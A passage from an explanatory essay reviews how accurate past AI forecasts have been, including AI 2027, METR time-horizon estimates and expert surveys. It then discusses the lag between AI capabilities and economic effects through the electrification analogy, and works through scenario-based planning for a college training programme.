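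The Olympiad forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions it could settle by mid-2025. The superforecasters' good record in forecasting elections or wars therefore gave them no clear advantage.

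The mathematics forecasts were badly wrong even after AI had begun to improve quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would do so by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

Todd names two other mistakes. Early in 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as tiny, although it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curve behind capability indices supports this comparison. With a slope of 1, the two rises are 0.71 and 0.81 units.

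Some developments came faster than people expected, but most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra made a mistake similar to Todd's. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend and added only a little for faster recent growth. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Faisal later reported that recent models can finish about a working week's work, which would put the time horizon near 40 hours. That is the top of her January range, so her revision may have gone too far.

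### How AI 2027 has done

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate its own development. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

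Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. An event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would come after 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or after 32 months at 75%.

Results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%, and AI gave researchers less help than the scenario described. The estimated pace also depends on the method of averaging. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%.

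The co-authors graded themselves, but they published every quantitative prediction and its result in a spreadsheet. Reality has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which is a good result for a scenario that predicted fast progress, particularly compared with the surveys. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so one of the predictions that had been furthest behind may now be one of the furthest ahead. That estimate depends on METR's assessment being right.

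### Predictions that came too early

In the 1960s, leading researchers were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. A few years earlier, he and Allen Newell had correctly predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, but they expected it within ten years and it took about forty.

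Company leaders and famous researchers still make this kind of mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 also failed, although by May 2026 it was writing over 80% of Anthropic's own code. Five predictions, chosen because they were well known, can't show how often such people are wrong. But Todd's review also found that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

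Experts also failed to predict some advances even shortly before they happened. Irpan recalls that Rémi Coulom, who built Go programs, thought superhuman play was about ten years away. AlphaGo reached that level two years later.

### Forecasts ten to twenty years ahead

The dates in almost all AGI forecasts are still in the future, so the best evidence on long-range accuracy comes from forecasts of other technologies. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected in 1967 to arrive before the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

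Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and again found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects. Both results are more encouraging for forecasts about AI that works on a computer than for forecasts about robots.

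Luke Muehlhauser (2019) is more cautious in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* He found that old forecasts were often too vague to grade and rarely came with probabilities, and that their difficulty was hard to judge. For example, someone who predicted in 1967 that computers would become more common deserves less credit than someone who predicted what people would use them for. Muehlhauser concluded that the historical record reveals little about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in AI, where forecasters have too few settled predictions to know how reliable they are.

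### Which forecasts to trust, and for how long

Extending the recent rate of progress has predicted measured quantities one or two years ahead better than most expert opinion has. Todd and Cotra predicted progress that was too slow, mainly because they gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. Extending the recent rate can still fail when a score is close to its maximum or a test has faults, as with SWE-bench Verified.

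Dates about five years ahead deserve much less confidence. No forecast of a superhuman AI researcher has reached its predicted date, and the AI Futures Project moved its central date by about five years when it corrected its own model. Readers should therefore allow an error of at least five years around any single median. They can place more trust in the other material the group publishes with its median, such as its assumptions and the full range of dates.

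For forecasts ten to twenty years ahead, the record gives more support to predictions of what AI will be able to do than of when, especially for work with information. Surveys that give dates of 2047 or 2116 cannot justify planning for a world without AGI in 2040, because small changes in wording shift the answers by more than a decade and respondents have recently underestimated the speed of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates but none was especially reliable.

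Forecasts should change as new evidence arrives, so frequent revision doesn't by itself show that forecasters don't know what they are doing, as critics often assume. Revisions count against a forecaster only if someone could have predicted their direction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and expects next month's evidence to move this to either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. The average is still 40%, so the forecast is consistent. If the forecaster thinks 60% is the more likely outcome, the forecast should already be higher than 40%.

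Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence of bias. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks many forecasters reacted too late in November, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. The large surveys have a more serious problem, because their dates keep moving earlier and respondents who know this should already have allowed for it in their answers.

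## From what AI can do to what follows for society

Even if the fastest forecasts are right and AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, a hospital would still need software that connects to its patient records, managers willing to buy it, doctors willing to change how they work, and a law on who is liable for mistakes. All of this takes time, so AI may be able to do a task long before that ability affects society.

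*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, is the best-known account of the steps between what AI can do and its effects on society. It distinguishes four steps: the invention of a method, companies' development of products that use it, people's decisions to use those products, and the slower adjustment of organisations, laws and habits. The table compares these steps for electric power in factories and for AI in a hospital.

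| Step | Electric power in factories | AI in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Light bulbs available by 1879 | A model can summarise a patient's history |
| Product | Generating stations in New York and London by 1881 | Software does this inside the hospital's record system |
| Adoption | Electric motors provide under 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and reach half in the 1920s | Doctors use the software for most patients |
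| Reorganisation of work | Factories put a motor on each machine and change their layout, mainly in the 1920s | The hospital changes who writes, checks and signs records |
| Effect on output and institutions | Manufacturing productivity surges in the 1920s | The hospital treats more patients, and medical schools change their courses |

### Forty years from power station to productivity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine but kept the shafts, so they gained little. History News Network says that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

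The large gains from electricity came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of production. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to 1880–1930. He found that electricity saved energy, but that the greater benefit was more output from the same labour and capital. Factories also had to change how they hired and trained workers, who gained autonomy.

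The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, says factory owners delayed electrification largely because of the cost of replacing steam-age factories that still worked. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge and compare American electrification with Britain's.

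The boom from electricity came in the 1920s, decades after 1881, and anyone judging the technology in 1900 by its effect on business would not have foreseen it. But this is one case, and the delay can vary between technologies. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), computers and communications raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early decades. Real wages stagnated early in the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose, according to the same article, so a technology's effect on output is not enough to tell who will benefit.

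### How far AI has got

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year equals about 0.3% of US economic output, although many of their customers are in other countries. Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth the price, but it doesn't show whether AI has raised their profits.

The wider economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. In a May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who reviewed the American figures and found unemployment below 5% and average growth. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, also thinks people are adopting AI in an entirely normal way.

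Counts of users can give a misleading picture of adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study of August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% in each hour of use:

gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain per hour = 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

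Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since, but the quantities to measure are still the share of hours worked with AI and the gain per hour. If workers used AI for 20% of their hours with the same gain per hour, productivity would be 5% higher.

Even a capability inside a popular product can go mostly unused. Kapoor and Narayanan report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 started to select the model automatically.

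### The argument for decades

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to be as large as those of electricity or the internet. They expect these effects to take decades, mainly because consequential uses have to be safe. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

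A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows the risk of moving faster. The company Epic trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool therefore looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

Learning from practice is also slower outside a simulation. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as was safe. Unwritten knowledge differs between offices, so each organisation may have to learn separately.

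Finally, AI may speed up parts of the work that aren't causing the delay. Earlier technology has already made many routine steps fast, and regulation or a lack of agreement often holds up the rest. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In a lawsuit, AI could help both sides write longer arguments without helping the court reach a better decision.

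The two have since clarified what would change their minds. The 2025 guide explains that their argument never depended on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough bears on whether it is right. It concedes in a footnote that the thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) keeps that exception but adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's October assessment of Anthropic makes the exception harder to dismiss.

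The delay also doesn't protect anyone from misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May, an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A government that expects slow effects on employment may still need to strengthen its computer security quickly.

### The argument for a shorter delay

A company that already has a general AI system can give it a new task by describing the task in writing, whereas a factory owner had to buy a motor for every machine. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this point and describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality" on which each step reduces the work of applying computers to a new task. If AI also needs fewer human examples for each new skill, companies have fewer separate products to build and test.

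AI could also do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as connecting old databases, rewriting procedures and teaching staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If some task remains out of reach, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train on the recordings. A separate essay, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies.

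Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in under a year and a half. This is close to a best case, because Anthropic makes the AI and automated tests can check much of the code. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still considered the project further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of tasks.

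How much this shortens the delay depends on which steps AI can speed up. Suppose a hospital system takes 1 year to build, 3 years to win over the staff, 6 years of reorganisation, and 5 years of safety trials and rule-making, or 15 years in total. If AI made the first three steps four times as fast, they would take 2.5 years instead of 10, and the total would fall to 7.5. Even if those steps took no time, the trials and rule-making would still take 5 years.

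Small effects in 2026 do not settle the dispute, because both sides expected them. Uses where AI is already reliable would be a better test:

| What to observe | Result that favours decades | Result that favours a shorter delay |
|---|---|---|
| A company's second and third uses of AI | Each takes about as long to introduce as the first | Each takes much less time |
| Engineers whom AI companies send to help customers | The number per customer stays the same | AI does most of their work |
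| New companies with no old procedures to replace | They grow no faster than established rivals | They quickly take the rivals' customers |
| Output per hour in work that AI does reliably | It stays flat for many years | It rises within a few years |

For work that people do on computers and can check easily, the delay will probably be shorter than it was for electricity, since there are no factories to rebuild. The case for a delay of decades is much stronger in medicine, schools and courts.

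### Three paths instead of one date

A planner can deal with this uncertainty by describing several possible paths and looking for decisions that work on more than one. The table below illustrates three paths and is not a forecast. On the fast path, AI takes over AI research before 2030 and does much of the work of adoption. On the current-trend path, limits on chips and power slow progress after about 2030, and a new use takes 10 to 15 years to spread. On the slow path, progress slows soon and adoption takes as long as it did for electricity.

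| Path | 5 years (2031) | 10 years (2036) | 20 years (2046) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI can do nearly all computer work, and new companies organise around it | Most office work has changed; law and physical work change more slowly | Few occupations resemble today's; income depends heavily on who owns and controls AI |
| Current trend | AI finishes long projects that are easy to check, while people set the aims | AI does most computer work in some fields and assists in the rest | Most organisations have rebuilt their work around AI |
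| Slow | AI is a cheap, common assistant | More people use it, but few occupations have changed much | The abilities of 2026 have spread fully and started to raise output strongly |

A college deciding now about a professional training programme might need three years to set it up and five to teach it, so the first graduates would start work around 2035. The college could train specialists for the job as it exists today. It could teach a broad foundation and leave specialisation to the last two years, which would cost more and produce slightly weaker specialists. Or it could cancel the programme and spend the money elsewhere.

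The values below are invented, and 100 is the value of specialist training if the job hardly changes.

| Policy | Fast path | Current trend | Slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist programme | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Flexible programme | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| Cancel | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The expected value of a policy is the sum of its three values, each multiplied by the probability of that path. If the chances are 20% fast, 50% current trend and 30% slow, the flexible programme is worth

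0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 80 = 69.5

Other probabilities can lead to a different choice:

| Chance of fast / current trend / slow | Specialist | Flexible | Cancel | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 57 | 69.5 | 27 | Flexible |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 81 | 75 | 12 | Specialist |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 20.5 | 47.3 | 52.5 | Cancel |

In an essay on the risk of human extinction from AI, Kapoor and Narayanan call estimates of that risk "feelings dressed up as numbers", because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to draw on. That is a fair objection to treating 69.5 as a measurement, but the college doesn't need exact probabilities. With these values, the specialist programme can be best only if the slow path has a chance above 56%, and cancelling can be best only if the fast path has a chance above 69%. People who disagree about AI can therefore still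 agree on the flexible programme, unless one of them is fairly sure of the slow or the fast path.

The result is more sensitive to how much value a programme loses by being flexible. If the flexible programme were worth 20 points less on every path, its expected value in the first row would fall to 49.5, below that of the specialist programme. The college might learn more by asking employers what they think of broadly trained graduates than by looking for a better forecast of AI.

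### Robust choices, reversible choices and early signals

A robust choice gives acceptable results on every path, even if it is not the best on any of them. One way to find it without using probabilities is to measure how far each policy falls behind the best one available on each path. The flexible programme is never more than 20 points behind, while the specialist programme can be 50 behind and cancelling can be 100 behind. Kapoor and Narayanan also advise governments to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. One example is collecting better data on how people use AI.

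A reversible choice lets planners act on what they learn later. Closing a college is hard to undo, because the teachers leave and a new programme would take another eight years to produce graduates. Narayanan similarly warns that people who stop building skills because they expect AI to replace them will have lost valuable years if AI instead makes skilled people more productive.

The flexible programme becomes more valuable if the college reviews it before students specialise. Suppose the review shows which path the world is on. On the fast path, the college stops early and gets 50 instead of 40, and on the slow path it adds specialist teaching and gets 90 instead of 80. With the first set of probabilities, the expected value rises from 69.5 to 74.5. The review is therefore worth 5 points, or less if the evidence is still unclear by then.

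Such a review works better if the college decides in advance what would change its plans. Otherwise it may explain away bad news or overreact to one impressive demonstration. It could adopt rules like these:

- If AI handles half of the profession's routine cases without correction in independent trials, redesign the specialist courses.
- If regulators also let AI handle those cases without a qualified person's signature, or if vacancies for new graduates fall by a third over two years, cut specialist places.
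- If none of this has happened by 2031, expand specialist teaching.

The second rule requires evidence of adoption as well as capability, because a capability can exist for years before employers use it. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to turn their agent tests into an early-warning system. They say that reaching the thresholds it will track is necessary but not always sufficient for large effects.

Reliability may give earlier warning than average scores. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring it separately from accuracy. Two agents may each complete 80% of cases, but if one fails only on one unusual kind of case, staff can keep those cases and hand over the rest, whereas if the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check all its work.

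### What to claim about 2046

Society is harder to predict than technology. In 2021, Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay about what 2026 would look like. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, it was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

Specific predictions for twenty years ahead also depend on many things going a particular way. Take the claim that AI will have replaced most secondary school mathematics teachers by 2046. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can teach as well as they do, a 70% chance that schools could then afford it, a 60% chance that the law would then allow it, and a 50% chance that parents would then accept it. The chance of all four is

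0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 17%

A school system can plan better with conditional forecasts. If AI teaches well but the law still requires an adult in every classroom, schools will need adults who are good at supervision and care, and those adults will spend less time explaining algebra. If the law changes too, the number of adults will depend on what parents want and what governments will pay for. Both forecasts remain useful whichever AI product schools use.

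Ranges serve the same purpose for quantities. Someone planning pensions for 2046 could test whether the plan stays solvent if wages grow slowly, if they grow quickly, and if most of the gains from AI go to the owners of companies. A planner in 1900 could have reasoned this way about cheap power in every workshop without foreseeing the jobs it created.
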